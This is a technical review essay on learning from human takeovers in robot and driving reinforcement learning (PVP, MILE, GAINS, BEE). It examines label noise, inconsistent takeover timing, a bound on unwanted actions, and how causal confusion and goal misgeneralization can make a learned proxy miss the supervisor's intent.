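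In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether takeovers should train only the critic. Their robot arm also learns from a reward for completing the task, and they argue that corrections can be weakened or distorted as they pass through the critic to the actor. Their method adds a loss that moves the actor directly towards the human action and away from the overridden one. A separate gate network sets the strength of this loss in each state. Training lowers that strength once the critic scores the policy's current action as high as the person's, so the robot can eventually do better than its supervisor.

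Mo and colleagues tested this on pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag, and their baselines included a modified PVP. They report that it learned faster and needed substantially less human intervention than earlier approaches. PVP4Real's cloning term and PPL's comparisons also train the actor directly, and both methods needed less human help than PVP. None of these experiments perfectly isolates the cause, but together they suggest that PVP leaves some information unused by training only the critic on the human action.

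### How far to trust the scores

Peng and colleagues tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best one, which inflates the results. If ten saved versions each had a true success rate of 0.80 and got 50 test drives, the best would score about 0.88 on average by luck alone. Every method benefits from this, so it can't explain PVP's lead of 0.72 over HACO, but PVP's lead of 0.04 over SAC could easily be luck.

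PVP's training doesn't need a hand-written measure of success, but the selection of the best version used one. Without such a measure, someone using PVP would have to choose a version another way, perhaps by watching test drives, or accept the final policy.

The supervised baselines were repeated fewer times than the reinforcement learning ones because human time was limited, and the results for HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and HACO don't show how much runs varied. HG-DAgger's success rate was nearly seven times as high in Tianjin as in the original experiment. Different roads and control devices may explain some of the difference, but it would be unwise to treat any of these baseline figures as precise.

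Peng and colleagues also told the students the goal of each task and how the simulator calculates the measures used to score their agents, such as success rate and route completion. The agent had no access to these measures, but the students could train it to score well on them. This is a reasonable way to check whether takeovers can communicate a known goal, and the results show that they can. The results are weaker evidence that the proxy captures what a particular driver wants, because the experimenters gave every driver the same main goal.

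Task success can also leave out part of what the supervisor cares about. In Mo and colleagues' bell task, the supervisor wanted the arm to approach from above so it wouldn't knock the bell over. Policies trained without the preference signal tended to rush towards the bell and often moved sideways close to it. Such an attempt still earns full reward if it rings the bell.

Peng and colleagues asked participants to make the car follow their own preferences as well as traffic rules, but only the compliance rating measured whether it did. A more direct test would assign each participant a preference that the success rate doesn't measure, such as leaving extra room beside parked cars, and then measure how much room the agent leaves when it drives alone.

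## What does a takeover, or its absence, say about what the person wants?

PVP can learn what a driver wants only to the extent that the driver's takeovers reflect it. It labels the human action +1 and the overridden action −1, on the assumption that the first is good and the second is bad. Peng and colleagues also assume that a person who doesn't intervene approves of what the car is doing. Each of these assumptions can fail on an ordinary drive.

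### What PVP assumes about the driver

Suppose a supervisor who has already taken over notices a red light one second late. For ten steps the supervisor keeps driving at full speed, and each of those steps gets +1. If the policy proposed braking, its proposals get −1. The supervisor wanted to stop at the light, but the labels favour driving towards it.

An overridden action can also be acceptable. If the policy is about to pass a parked van with plenty of room, a nervous supervisor may take over and wait behind the van. Passing then gets −1, although it would have done no harm and the supervisor might not have minded. Peng and colleagues told participants to intervene whenever they would have driven differently, so some −1 labels probably reflect a difference in style rather than a mistake.

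The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. A supervisor who looks at a phone for five seconds doesn't judge any of the 50 steps that pass. PVP's loss doesn't reward those steps directly, but any mistake among them avoids the −1 it would have received under an attentive supervisor. Peng and colleagues also aim for a policy that minimises interventions, and by that measure a distracted supervisor looks the same as a satisfied one.

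Participants in the PVP experiments were probably attentive, since no session lasted longer than an hour and they rested for at least three hours afterwards. Someone who supervises a car on a daily commute may pay less attention.

Peng and colleagues list the need for good demonstrations and constant attention among the limitations of their method. They suggest adding a cost function to the training environment to penalise the results of bad demonstrations. However, somebody would have to write that function, which is the kind of work PVP is meant to avoid.

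The harm done by bad labels depends on whether the person's errors are random or systematic. For example, a person might take over repeatedly in the same state, choosing the better of two actions 60 per cent of the time while the policy proposes the worse one. In the other 40 per cent, the person chooses the worse action and the policy proposes the better one. The label loss pulls each action's score towards the average of its labels, which are +1 when the person chooses it and −1 when the policy proposes it. The better action therefore settles at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the worse one at −0.2. The gap between them is 0.4, down from 2 without errors, but the policy still picks the better action. If the person chooses the worse action more than half the time, that action gets the higher score, and collecting more takeovers doesn't help.

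### A limit on unwanted actions during training

In an appendix, Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how often the car does something the person doesn't want. They use the hidden indicator *C*(*s*, *a*), which is 1 if an action violates the person's intention and 0 otherwise. The limit depends on three rates:

- κ is the share of steps in which the policy does something unwanted and the person fails to take over.
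- ε is how often the person's own action is unwanted.
- ψ is the share of steps in which the person is in control.

At each step, either the policy does something unwanted without being stopped, which happens at a rate of at most κ, or the person is in control and makes a mistake, which adds at most εψ. Adding up all future steps with the discount factor gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

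In the MetaDrive experiment with a keyboard, ψ was 0.37 and γ was 0.99. Peng and colleagues don't estimate the other two rates, so take κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02 as an illustration. A κ of 0.01 could mean that the policy does something unwanted in 5 per cent of steps and the supervisor misses a fifth of those. The limit is then

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.37}{1 - 0.99} = \frac{0.0174}{0.01} = 1.74$$

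If every action were unwanted, the discounted total would be 100, so 1.74 corresponds to unwanted actions in about 1.7 per cent of steps. Missed takeovers account for 1.00 of the 1.74, and the person's own mistakes for 0.74.

This limit applies to the mixed policy (the car and its supervisor together), not to the learned policy that drives alone afterwards. It holds however bad the learned policy is. For example, if the supervisor drives the whole way, κ is 0, ψ is 1 and the limit is 2. Peng and colleagues write that the appendix will show how poor human behaviour damages learning, but the theorem doesn't involve learning.

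The theorem also has no term for unnecessary takeovers. A supervisor who takes over at the slightest doubt will miss fewer mistakes, which lowers κ and may well lower the limit. But that supervisor also fills the human buffer with −1 labels on acceptable actions, so behaviour that makes training safer can make the labels worse.

The proof also has a gap. Peng and colleagues state their assumptions about κ and ε for the states a person would visit when driving alone, but the proof applies them to the states that the mixed policy visits. A competent driver never has two wheels on the verge at 60 km/h, so an error rate measured on that driver's own trips doesn't cover this situation. If the car spends one step in twenty in unfamiliar states like this, and in half of those steps the policy does something unwanted that the supervisor misses, that alone would add about 2.5 to the total.

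Even if the states were the same, the term εψ would require that people make no more mistakes during takeovers than on average. If all their mistakes happened during takeovers, the assumptions would allow a total of (κ + ε)/(1 − γ), or 3 in the example. Measuring κ in the states the car reaches during training, and ε only during takeovers, solves both problems. But people may be least reliable in these situations.

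### When people step in

The most detailed evidence comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues, who found that people tend to take over when progress stalls rather than after a single bad action. Their eight participants, all experienced in controlling robots remotely, supervised 24 training runs totaling about 200,000 steps and were in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

To test the finding, the researchers used simple rules to predict, on data they had set aside, when people would step in.

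| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random, as often as people stepped in | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule did best, in a version that checked whether the estimated value had dropped by more than a set amount over the previous nine steps, but about five out of six of its predictions were wrong. Stalled progress evidently explains only part of why people step in, and the quality of the current action also has some influence.

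The study's procedure may also have contributed to the result. According to its appendix, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the instruction partly produced the finding. The robot was also a simulated arm, which can't hurt anyone. Peng and colleagues say that most takeovers in their driving experiments happened when the car was close to an accident or driving poorly, so drivers may react more to a single dangerous action than these participants did.

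If people take over in response to the last few seconds, PVP often assigns its −1 to the wrong action, because it penalizes the policy's next action, which may be fine.

Participants' corrections were also poor by the study's measure. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps needed to finish the task after a given action by the number needed after the best action. If the task would take 20 more steps after the given action and 10 after the best one, the score is 2. Corrections scored 3.16 on average, compared with 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations and 1 for a reference policy the researchers had trained. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it had been at the start.

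The most worrying result for PVP is that, across participants and tasks, the human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. In the rest, PVP's labels would have favoured the human's action even though it was no better than the robot's, and often worse.

These figures probably overstate how often people acted against their own wishes. The study's value function measures only how quickly an action leads to success, so a slow, careful correction counts as a bad one. Actions close to the goal may also account for much of the 3.16 average, because a delay of a few steps there multiplies the remaining time. Some of the disagreement came from different strategies. The final policies and the people both succeeded in about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts, but a person who expects an object to be grasped from the left, for example, may interrupt a good grasp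 from the right.

The results are still evidence against treating takeovers as ordinary demonstrations that happen at useful moments. If people make more mistakes during takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations, estimating the theorem's ε from ordinary driving gives too low a value.

How people decide when to take over also affects how we should read experiments with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two tasks and ranked the methods by success. A simulated supervisor that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking, while one that reacted to single bad actions produced a different ranking and favoured HG-DAgger. With only six methods and two tasks, the perfect match could be partly luck, but a method's lead in simulation may depend on how the simulation's designers think people behave.

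### How consistent is the timing?

Even the same person doesn't always take over at the same moment. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have taken over.

More than half of each operator's takeovers differed in timing by over 10 frames (a third of a second). The second operator was less consistent. About 39 per cent of their takeovers differed by 20 to 50 frames, and 13 per cent by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

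In a driving simulator that runs at ten steps a second, a difference of a third of a second is about three steps, and the car's situation may hardly change in that time. A difference of 3.3 seconds is 33 steps. With a gap that long, the same supervisor might label a gentle correction at the edge of the lane on one drive and an emergency manoeuvre on the next, and the steps in between would get labels only on the first drive.

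Watching a video differs from supervising a robot, since nothing depends on the viewer's reaction. The operators may also have intervened earlier on later viewings because they remembered how each video ended. And two people are too few to show how much supervisors vary in general. But the videos were identical each time, so the robot's behaviour can't explain any of the variation.

### Treating silence as evidence

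One way to deal with unreliable takeovers is to model why people step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that a supervisor compares two things: how good their own action would be, and how good they expect the robot's to be. The supervisor can't see the robot's next action, so this expectation comes from a mental model of the robot, written π̂. The probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

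Φ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5, and larger numbers into probabilities closer to 1. The constant *c* represents the effort of intervening. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a person is more likely to step in when a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because more is at stake.

The formula lets us calculate how much we learn when the person doesn't take over. Suppose the robot's expected action is either as good as the person's or 3 points worse.

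| Effort of intervening | Chance of silence if the action is as good | Chance of silence if it is 3 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| *c* = 3 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

If the action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the absence of a takeover lowers the chance that it was bad to about 3 per cent when intervening is easy, but only to 33 per cent when it takes more effort. So the absence of a takeover can be good evidence that a driver with both hands on the wheel approves, but it is weak evidence if the driver would have to reach for a switch.

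MILE estimates these values without a reward or a separate critic. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, and that the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between their log probabilities. A network that predicts how likely a person is to choose each action can therefore also compare the actions' values. A second network represents the mental model. Training adjusts both networks to predict at every step whether the person took over, and also trains the first to imitate the person's actions during takeovers. Steps without a takeover therefore affect the policy directly, which they don't in PVP.

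With 15 training episodes, MILE came first or tied for first on four simulated tasks. But the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which gave it an advantage over methods that make different assumptions. The test with a real person and robot arm is more convincing. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, starting from a policy that couldn't complete the task. MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three attempts each, while HG-DAgger and two methods that give corrections extra weight in imitation improved little.

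Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested whether the formula predicts when people take over. Ten participants supervised the robot on the same task and controlled it for about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained only to classify them, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in.

The participants had watched three attempts by the starting policy, so they had some idea of what the robot would do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE assumes people have an accurate mental model of the robot. If people trust the robot too much, they don't take over because they expect a good action, and MILE may treat this as approval of a bad one.

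They also acknowledge that the formula considers only the current state, while people may wait to see whether the robot recovers, the kind of delay that Teegavarapu and colleagues found. Another weakness is that the researchers chose the constant *c* by hand rather than measuring it, so how much MILE learns from the absence of a takeover depends partly on their choice. The constant ranged from 3 to 150 across tasks, and another setting, which determines how sharply the probability changes, also varied.

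### Allowing for erratic timing

Zhang and colleagues don't try to explain when people step in. Their method, GAINS, gives the robot 10 points for success and −1 for the step before a takeover, much like RLIF's penalty. With inconsistent supervisors, the same action in nearly the same state may lead to a penalty on one attempt and not on the next. An ordinary critic learns only the average result. GAINS trains critics to predict a range of possible results, and the robot uses this range to choose cautiously while it practises:

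1. The policy suggests several actions.
2. For each action, the computer averages the lower part of the predicted range, for example the lowest 70 per cent.
3. The robot carries out the action with the highest such average.

Suppose one action leads to 10 points half the time and −1 the other half, while another always leads to 4. The averages are 4.5 and 4, so an ordinary critic rates the first action higher. But the first action averages only about 2.1 over the lowest 70 per cent of its results, so GAINS picks the second, safer action.

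GAINS succeeded in 94 per cent of trials on a simulated box-arranging task, 44 percentage points more than RLIF and 67 more than HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method that mainly imitates good actions from its data did about as well as GAINS. GAINS also trained real robots to pick up a spoon and plug in a USB connector, with over 90 per cent success after 35 to 60 minutes of training.

In the simulated tests, people decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrections. On the two tasks where GAINS clearly led, the researchers had trained those programs with GAINS, so the corrections may have suited it unusually well.

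Tests that removed parts of the method also leave the cause of the improvement unclear. Success at arranging boxes fell by 13.4 percentage points without the cautious choice of actions, and it also fell when a single score replaced the range. But it fell by 30.7 points when the researchers removed an adjustment that suits the loss function to the large reward for success, and that adjustment has little to do with inconsistent supervisors.

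### Trusting consistent corrections

People may be consistent about some parts of a correction and not others. Several drivers might brake equally hard for a cyclist but steer left by different amounts. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to determine how closely a robot should follow its supervisor.

Their robot starts with a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Online training leaves this model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust its proposals. A separate correction model learns from takeovers how a person would correct each proposal, and how much such corrections vary in each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint. The adjusted action then has to satisfy

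$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \text{a fixed limit}$$

Here *D* is the number of dimensions, *a*ᵢ is the policy's action in dimension *i*, *â*ᵢ is the predicted human correction and σᵢ is its predicted spread. If the policy differs from the correction by 0.2 in a dimension with a spread of 0.1, that dimension contributes 4 to the sum. The same difference in a dimension with a spread of 0.3 contributes only about 0.44. The policy therefore has to stay close to the predicted correction where human corrections agree, and can move further from it to increase the task reward where they vary.

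SiLRI, an earlier method, also adjusts how strongly the robot imitates people according to how uncertain their actions are. According to Zhao and colleagues, SiLRI sets one strength for the whole action in each state, so it can't follow the braking closely while ignoring the steering. In their data from a phone-charging task, the spread of corrections differed about threefold between the joints of the robot's arm, which supports treating the joints separately.

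The table compares success rates with the same amount of robot data. RLT also learns from takeovers, but it replaces the robot's stored proposal with the human correction. DSRL has no special way of using corrections.

| Task | Before online training | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
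| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

People also controlled a smaller share of steps when training BEE (30.5 per cent on average) than when training RLT (49.0 per cent). Some of BEE's lead comes from learning faster, since RLT reached 96.7 per cent on the charger with about three times as much data. Zhao and colleagues also tested SiLRI on some of the tasks and report that it didn't reach competitive performance with the same amount of data.

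A more direct test of the weighting is to treat all dimensions equally and keep the rest of BEE the same. This version matched BEE on the phone charger task, where there was little room for improvement, but did much worse on the snack packet task. Training the policy directly on the raw corrections also did badly there. At least on that task, it seems to matter which parts of a correction the robot follows.

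However, consistent corrections can be bad. If a supervisor brakes late at every junction, BEE would keep the policy close to late braking. Variation can also reflect a real preference. If a driver gives cyclists more room in the rain and the sensors don't detect rain, the difference looks like noise, and BEE would give the policy more freedom in how much room to leave.

BEE and GAINS have a task reward that can steer the policy away from a bad habit if the habit makes the task fail. PVP has no reward, so a driver who always brakes late gives late braking +1 every time.

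## Does the proxy learn the intent or surface features of the demonstrations?

Suppose a supervisor trains a car with PVP and takes over to brake whenever a pedestrian steps into the road. All the training happens in daylight, and the car's camera also sees the dashboard, where a light shows while the brake is on. The supervisor's intent is to avoid hitting anyone. Daylight and the dashboard light are surface features, since they accompany the braking but aren't the reason for it. The critic gets only states, actions and labels, and several rules would fit these about equally well:

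- Brake when there is a pedestrian ahead.
- Brake when there is a pedestrian ahead and it is daytime.
- Brake when there is a marked crossing ahead (if every pedestrian in training used one).
- Keep braking while the dashboard light is on.

The last rule fits well, even though it sounds silly. The light is off when the takeover begins and comes on once the supervisor has braked for one step, so in a three-second takeover, 29 of the 30 pairs of labels show braking with the light on. In ordinary driving, the light is off and the supervisor isn't braking. A critic that relied on the light would get only the first pair of the takeover wrong, but that pair matters most because it shows when to start braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that a driving policy can mistake such a light for the cause of braking when it is the effect.

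### Same goal, different controls

The most direct evidence about PVP comes from an experiment in which Peng and colleagues varied the control device. Supervisors had the same goal in MetaDrive whether they used a steering wheel, a keyboard or a gamepad, but each device affects how people steer. If an agent learns what its supervisor wants, the device should make little difference.

| Device | Method | Steps driven by the human (of 40,000) | Crashes per test drive | Success rate |
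|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | HACO | 21,200 | 1.45 | 0.355 |
| Steering wheel | PVP | 10,300 | 1.54 | 0.808 |
| Keyboard | HACO | 19,200 | 1.65 | 0.139 |
| Keyboard | PVP | 14,600 | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| Gamepad | HACO | 28,400 | 1.97 | 0.0 |
| Gamepad | PVP | 7,400 | 1.31 | 0.920 |

Peng and colleagues blame HACO's results on its unbounded scores, which reinforce extreme actions such as pushing a gamepad's stick all the way. On a keyboard, each press changes the steering or acceleration by a small amount, so extreme values are rarer.

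The explanation is plausible because the critic learns to assign higher value to whatever distinguishes the person's action from the policy's. If the policy steers 0.3 to the left and the person pushes the stick all the way to 1.0, that difference includes how hard the person's thumb pressed. A shortage of labels wasn't the problem, since HACO's gamepad agent received more human steps than any other agent in the table and still did worst.

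But the gamepad can't be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues also tested saved HACO agents on a straight road in CARLA, where the steering should stay close to zero. The CARLA supervisors had used a steering wheel, yet the agents' steering drifted further from zero as training went on. An unlimited critic could still be the cause, as could another difference between HACO and PVP.

PVP's success rate stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 across the three control devices, so what it learned about reaching the destination doesn't seem to depend much on the device. Its crash rate varied more, from 0.90 per drive with the keyboard to 1.54 with the wheel, though the supervisors presumably disliked crashes equally with all three. The keyboard agent also had the most human steps, which may be why it crashed least. Peng and colleagues report the spread across runs only for PVP with the keyboard, so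 some of these differences could be due to chance.

Changing the device changes surface features of the supervisor's actions, but not the scene. All three devices were used on the same kinds of roads with the same kinds of traffic. If some feature of those scenes always accompanied good driving, PVP could have relied on it with every device and still scored about 0.9. The comparison is good evidence that PVP can ignore habits that come from steering with a thumbstick, but it doesn't show whether PVP would confuse a pedestrian with a crossing.

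### Low error, wrong rule

Researchers have studied this confusion more closely in other kinds of learner. De Haan and colleagues trained policies to imitate experts in five simple control tasks and video games. For each task, they trained two policies using the same network and demonstrations. One received only the usual observations, and the other also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the video games as a small number in a corner of the screen.

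The policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely, even though the information should have been harmless. Their error on held-out demonstrations was close to zero, so the problem only became apparent when they had to act by themselves. In Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better than the policy without it but scored fewer points.

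The previous action helps predict the expert's next action because experts usually do much the same thing from one moment to the next. In the MountainCar task, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the next one, while the two features that determined the next action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits with it. The strength of these associations alone is therefore not a good basis for excluding the previous action.

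De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving result by Dequan Wang and co-workers from Grand Theft Auto V. A cloned policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that couldn't, but it had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4) and needed more interventions (2.9 versus 1.3). The collision counts varied a lot, so their exact ratio is unreliable.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and says it is widespread. It could affect PVP too. In PVP's Grand Theft Auto experiment, the policy's input included the car's throttle and steering, which largely reveal its last action. A policy that repeats its last action would never pull away from a standstill, and PVP agents sometimes failed to do so without equal sampling. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such steps. Both explanations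 may be right, since copying works best when changes of action are rare. A simple test would be to retrain the agent without the throttle and steering readings, since it had probably been copying if it drove better without them.

Unlike cloning, PVP learns a score and then maximises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied a learner that does the same with a reward. A program that knew the true reward picked the better attempt from each pair of recorded attempts. A network learned a reward that agreed with these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a robot to maximise it. The table shows the results with 52,326 comparisons per task.

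| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, where the learned reward is accurate on test data but a policy that maximises it does badly. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a total of 45 and the good one 3.4, so the optimiser wasn't at fault.

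The bad policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, fast movement was only slightly correlated with high reward. But the arm could spin much faster than it had in those recordings, so maximising the score turned a small error into a large one. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction rather than closer to the mouth, so the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

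More data helped in some tasks but not in others. Success at feeding rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.60 with the full set, but success at scratching never got above about 0.01. Removing irrelevant inputs generally helped. But when the network couldn't observe the food, which is relevant, success at feeding fell from 0.97 to 0.04, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward reached 0.99 without observing the food, so the task was still possible and the problem was in the learned reward.

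In one simulated running task, the learned reward roughly matched the true reward, given enough comparisons. The true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe directly. A simple intent like "go forward" may be fairly easy to learn, which would fit with PVP being better at reaching the destination than at avoiding crashes.

### When the reward is correct

These failures can occur even when agents are trained with a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end.

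In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can be worse than incompetence, because a skilled agent can get further toward that wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) links goal misgeneralisation to causal confusion, in which an agent is mistaken about which feature matters. Researchers had mostly treated causal confusion as a reason for agents to fail altogether, but it can also produce an agent that competently does something else.

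Langosco and colleagues also compared the values the critic gave to 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The critic had learned to value the place where the coin used to be, since its values were much higher near the end of the level and the coin made no discernible difference.

The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. PVP's actor should stay closer to its critic, because TD3 trains the actor directly on the critic's scores, while the algorithm in these experiments uses the critic less directly. Even so, testing only the critic or only the driving could miss a problem.

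Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, and found that agents could then handle coins placed anywhere.

Without such variety, what the network learns depends on which feature is easier for it to learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in the training data made colour more important than shape.

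### What takeovers can separate

PVP should arguably be less prone to these mistakes than cloning, because a supervisor can correct them during training. If a cloned policy brakes only when the dashboard light is on, nobody finds out until it drives alone. A PVP policy with the same fault drives towards a pedestrian while a supervisor is watching. The supervisor takes over, and the first step of the takeover shows that the car should brake even with the light off. In the PVP4Real paper, Peng and colleagues make the related claim that reinforcement learning is less vulnerable to spurious correlations because the policy is trained on the results of its own actions.

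De Haan and colleagues' experiments partly support this. GAIL, an imitation method that learns by acting in the environment, did about as well whether or not its input included the previous action, though it needed around 1,500 attempts at the Hopper task. DAgger, which collects expert labels for states the learner reaches, also overcame the confusion, but only after hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

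PVP may get fewer useful labels than its totals suggest. Only the first step of a takeover shows when to start braking, and if the 14,600 human steps in the MetaDrive keyboard run came in takeovers of about three seconds, there were only about 490 first steps. Equal sampling doesn't help, because it doesn't favour these steps over the rest of the human buffer. The tasks are too different to say whether 490 would be enough.

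De Haan and colleagues trained a set of policies that each relied on a different subset of the inputs, then asked the expert only about the states where these policies disagreed most. In MountainCar and Hopper, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, although it didn't work in the Atari games. A PVP supervisor instead reacts to what the car does, so if two rules lead to the same driving throughout training, no takeover will distinguish them.

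Tien and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They repeatedly sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, added comparisons with those attempts to the training data, and retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward was still accurate on test data, but the policy still performed poorly. A takeover is more informative than a comparison because it shows when the person stepped in and supplies a better action. But the result shows that feedback on a learner's own behaviour doesn't always correct a bad reward.

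PVP's paired labels are another advantage, because they contrast two actions in the same state. However, they can only separate features that differ between the two actions. If the person brakes when the policy would have carried on, the pair shows that braking was better. It can't show whether the pedestrian, the daylight or the crossing made braking better, because all three are the same for both actions.

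A toy critic makes this concrete. Let *P* be 1 if there is a pedestrian ahead and *D* be 1 if it is daytime, and otherwise 0. The critic scores braking with two weights and a constant:

$$Q(s,\text{brake}) = w_P P + w_D D + c, \qquad Q(s,\text{carry on}) = -Q(s,\text{brake})$$

Suppose the supervisor has braked for a pedestrian in daylight when the policy wanted to carry on, and carried on along a clear road in daylight when the policy wanted to brake. The targets for braking are +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. All three critics in this table meet both targets exactly, so each has a label loss of 0:

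| *w*_P, *w*_D, *c* | Pedestrian, day | Clear road, day | Pedestrian, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

At night, the first critic assigns a higher value to braking for the pedestrian than to driving on, the second values both equally, and the third assigns a higher value to driving on. A thousand more daytime takeovers wouldn't distinguish between the critics, but one takeover for a pedestrian at night would rule out the second and third. Neural networks are more complicated, but Langosco and colleagues' result with 2 per cent of levels suggests that a few well-chosen exceptions can be enough for them too.

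Takeovers should therefore work best on features that change with the policy's own driving, such as its speed, its position in the lane or the dashboard light. A bad policy will produce unusual combinations of these, and the supervisor will correct them. But the policy can't change the time of day or the location of a crossing, so if all the training takes place on sunny afternoons, all the takeovers will too.

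The problem is harder when the supervisor responds to features that only they can observe. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that remedies for covariate shift change which situations count in training, but not the relationship between the learner's observations and the expert's actions. If a driver brakes for children the car's sensors can't detect, more takeovers will add more examples of braking for no reason the car can observe.

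Much recent work tries to solve the problem by means other than collecting more actions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of people's gaze to steer a cloned policy's attention towards what matters. This could suit PVP, since the supervisor is already watching the road, but people also look at things they don't act on.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) instead trains a robot's policy to learn on its own which parts of its observations matter. The system, Causal-ACT, did better than both the same kind of policy without this step and a policy trained with randomly varied scenes. But its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, too many for the system to try every subset.

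If two features always appear together in the data, even a perfect search can't determine which one matters. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until somebody moves the bowl.

### What new roads can show

PVP's success rate in MetaDrive was measured on scenes the agent never saw in training. This is good evidence that the agent didn't just memorise the training roads. But the same program generated both sets of scenes, so a shortcut that works in one will probably work in the other.

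CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of games that generate levels automatically to test generalisation. Langosco and colleagues' agents handled new levels well as long as the coin was in its usual place. Tests on only those levels would have suggested that the agents were pursuing the coin. For the same reason, de Haan and colleagues' held-out demonstrations and Tien and colleagues' new comparisons did not reveal reliance on surface features.

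Surface features may be less of a concern in MetaDrive than in a real car, because the agent's input is a list of numbers describing the car, its route and its surroundings, with no sunlight or dashboard to cause confusion. The PVP4Real delivery robot learned from colour and depth images, which contain many more features that could happen to accompany the right action.

### A test that would separate them

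None of the PVP paper's experiments trains an agent with a surface feature that always accompanies the intent and then separates the two. A simulator with pedestrians would make this fairly easy:

1. Build training scenes in which every pedestrian is at a marked crossing and every marked crossing has a pedestrian.
2. Have supervisors train PVP agents in these scenes, taking over as usual.
3. Test the agents alone in four kinds of scene: with a pedestrian at a crossing, a pedestrian elsewhere, an empty crossing, and neither.
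4. Have the same supervisors drive through the test scenes themselves.

The last step is necessary because the experimenters might be wrong about the intent. Some people slow down at an empty crossing in case somebody steps out. If a supervisor does this, an agent that also slows down hasn't made a mistake.

To test the critic, the experimenters could measure the gap *G* between its scores for braking and for carrying on. The effect of the pedestrian is the average change in *G* when a pedestrian is added to a scene:

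$$E_{\text{pedestrian}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(G_{\text{both}} - G_{\text{crossing}}) + (G_{\text{pedestrian}} - G_{\text{neither}})\big]$$

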